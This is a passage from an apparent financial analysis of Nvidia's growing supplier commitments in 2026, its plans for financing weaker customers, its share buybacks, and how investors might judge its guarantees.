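Nvidia has promised far more money to its suppliers than to its customers. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to its filings and secwatch.observer. Quarterly revenue rose by 42% over the same six months. The October commitments equal six quarters of net income at the current rate.

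Most of the July commitments were for memory and manufacturing capacity. Nvidia expected 96% of the payments to suppliers to fall due by January 2029, before most of the Ohio campus was likely to open. It can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders, though changes may cost it money.

Nvidia has made these commitments because it can't make enough chips. In August, Huang forecast that revenue would grow by 70% the following year. According to Fortune (2026), he said demand was growing faster than that but supply limited what Nvidia could deliver. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028, according to Shilov.

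If fourth-quarter revenue matches Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion. To grow 70% the next year, Nvidia would need customers to spend nearly $300 billion more, or about $720 billion in total. If the platforms raised the full $500 billion over five years and paid for complete data centres, they would bring Nvidia $58 billion to $70 billion of sales a year. That would be about a fifth of the increase if the sales were new.

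Over a longer period, the supply commitments imply even larger sales. If all $390 billion became the cost of products that Nvidia sold, those products would bring in about $1.4 trillion at the margin Nvidia forecast in November, or $1.6 trillion at its July margin. Customers would have to spend that much from their own cash or from borrowing. The estimate is rough because Nvidia has other costs and may cancel some orders.

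#### How the commitments change the decision to finance a customer

Large supply commitments also give Nvidia a stronger reason to help customers who can't pay. In the earlier $10 example, a supplier that bought shares in a failed customer lost $2.50, the cost of making the chips, which it could have avoided by not making them.

Now suppose the supplier has already promised the $2.50 to its own suppliers and has no other buyer. The table compares its choices.

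| Choice | Supplier's cash if the customer fails | If the shares keep their $10 value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to finance the customer and leave the chips unsold | $2.50 down | $2.50 down |
| Buy $10 of shares in the customer | $2.50 down | $2.50 down, but owns $10 of shares |

Financing the customer can no longer leave the supplier worse off and might give it a valuable stake, so the supplier has little reason to turn down even a very risky customer.

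Nvidia was not in this position in November 2026, because it had more demand than it could supply. If it refused to sell chips to one customer, it could sell them to another. Memory was also scarce, so Nvidia might have been able to resell some of what it had ordered. The incentive would appear if demand fell short after Nvidia had committed to pay for the supplies.

If such a shortfall left Nvidia unable to use or cancel a fifth of its $390 billion of commitments, it would have $78 billion of unwanted supplies, more than its net income for the October quarter. A loss of that size would be about 17 times the $4.5 billion charge it took in early 2025, when new American export restrictions left it with excess stock and purchase obligations for the H20, a chip it had designed for China.

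#### Which customers would need help

Nvidia expects its large cloud customers and other companies with good credit ratings to keep finding their own land, power and buildings. It is concerned about neoclouds and AI developers, the main customers the platforms are meant to help.

Nvidia's data-centre sales to the group that includes those customers almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the October quarter, or 44% of its data-centre revenue. The group consists of neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses. The figure overstates sales to financially weak customers, because the group also includes governments and established companies, and some of the neoclouds' capacity goes to the largest cloud companies. Still, Nvidia would find it much harder to use its supplies if these customers could not raise money.

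Nvidia says it secures data-centre sites with the same discipline it applies to chip supplies, acting when it can see customer demand. Both commitments make sense if that demand arrives. If it doesn't, Nvidia will lose money on both at the same time, because customers who can't pay their rent won't be buying chips either.

Nvidia also spent $28.1 billion, 43% of its net income, on dividends and share buybacks in the October quarter. In September its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, leaving $227.3 billion authorised at the end of October, nearly twice the ceiling on its guarantees. Nvidia can stop buying shares at any time, so it could keep more cash if the risk of having to pay out on them increased, though it can't recover what it has already spent.

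### The platforms after three months

The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that the six firms had not yet put up any money, which is the clearest evidence of the platforms' progress. An agreement could have been signed but not funded, but the report means the platforms had not yet helped pay for any of Nvidia's sales.

The delay is not evidence that the plan has failed. Executives said in August that the first deals would reach the market within months, and a loan of $20 billion or more takes time to arrange. But Nvidia warned in its August quarterly report that the memorandums might never lead to final agreements.

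Strong demand for CoreWeave's loan in early December showed that lenders were still willing to finance Nvidia's chips in other ways. But that loan depended on a contract with Meta, which has a strong credit rating, so it provides little evidence of whether investors will lend to the customers with weaker credit the platforms are meant to serve.

Nvidia's results for the October quarter also came too early to test the plan. Revenue grew 20% in three months without any money from the platforms, so Nvidia evidently did not need them for short-term growth. But those sales benefited from Nvidia's other support, including its share purchases, and it is impossible to tell from them how much customers would have bought without it.

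### The autumn fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in October and November. Just before Nvidia announced its results, the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped nearly 860 points in one day, International Business Times reported. A fall across the whole market makes it harder to tell what investors thought of Nvidia's financing.

Huang's resignation makes it harder still. He left in November for personal reasons, although Technopolis News described him as "ousted". It also reported that 197,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed a petition for his return. Huang had led Nvidia since its founding in 1993 and negotiated the plan with the six firms himself. Investors who thought the guarantees were safe could still have sold Nvidia's shares because they were worried about losing him.

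Nvidia's bond prices would be a better guide than its share price to what investors think of the guarantees. Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, before it signed the Ohio deal, at interest rates between 4.25% and 5.625%. If investors came to expect Nvidia to pay large sums on its guarantees, they should demand a higher yield on those bonds than on those of companies with similar credit ratings. A change of chief executive would probably affect that gap in yields less than it affected the share price.
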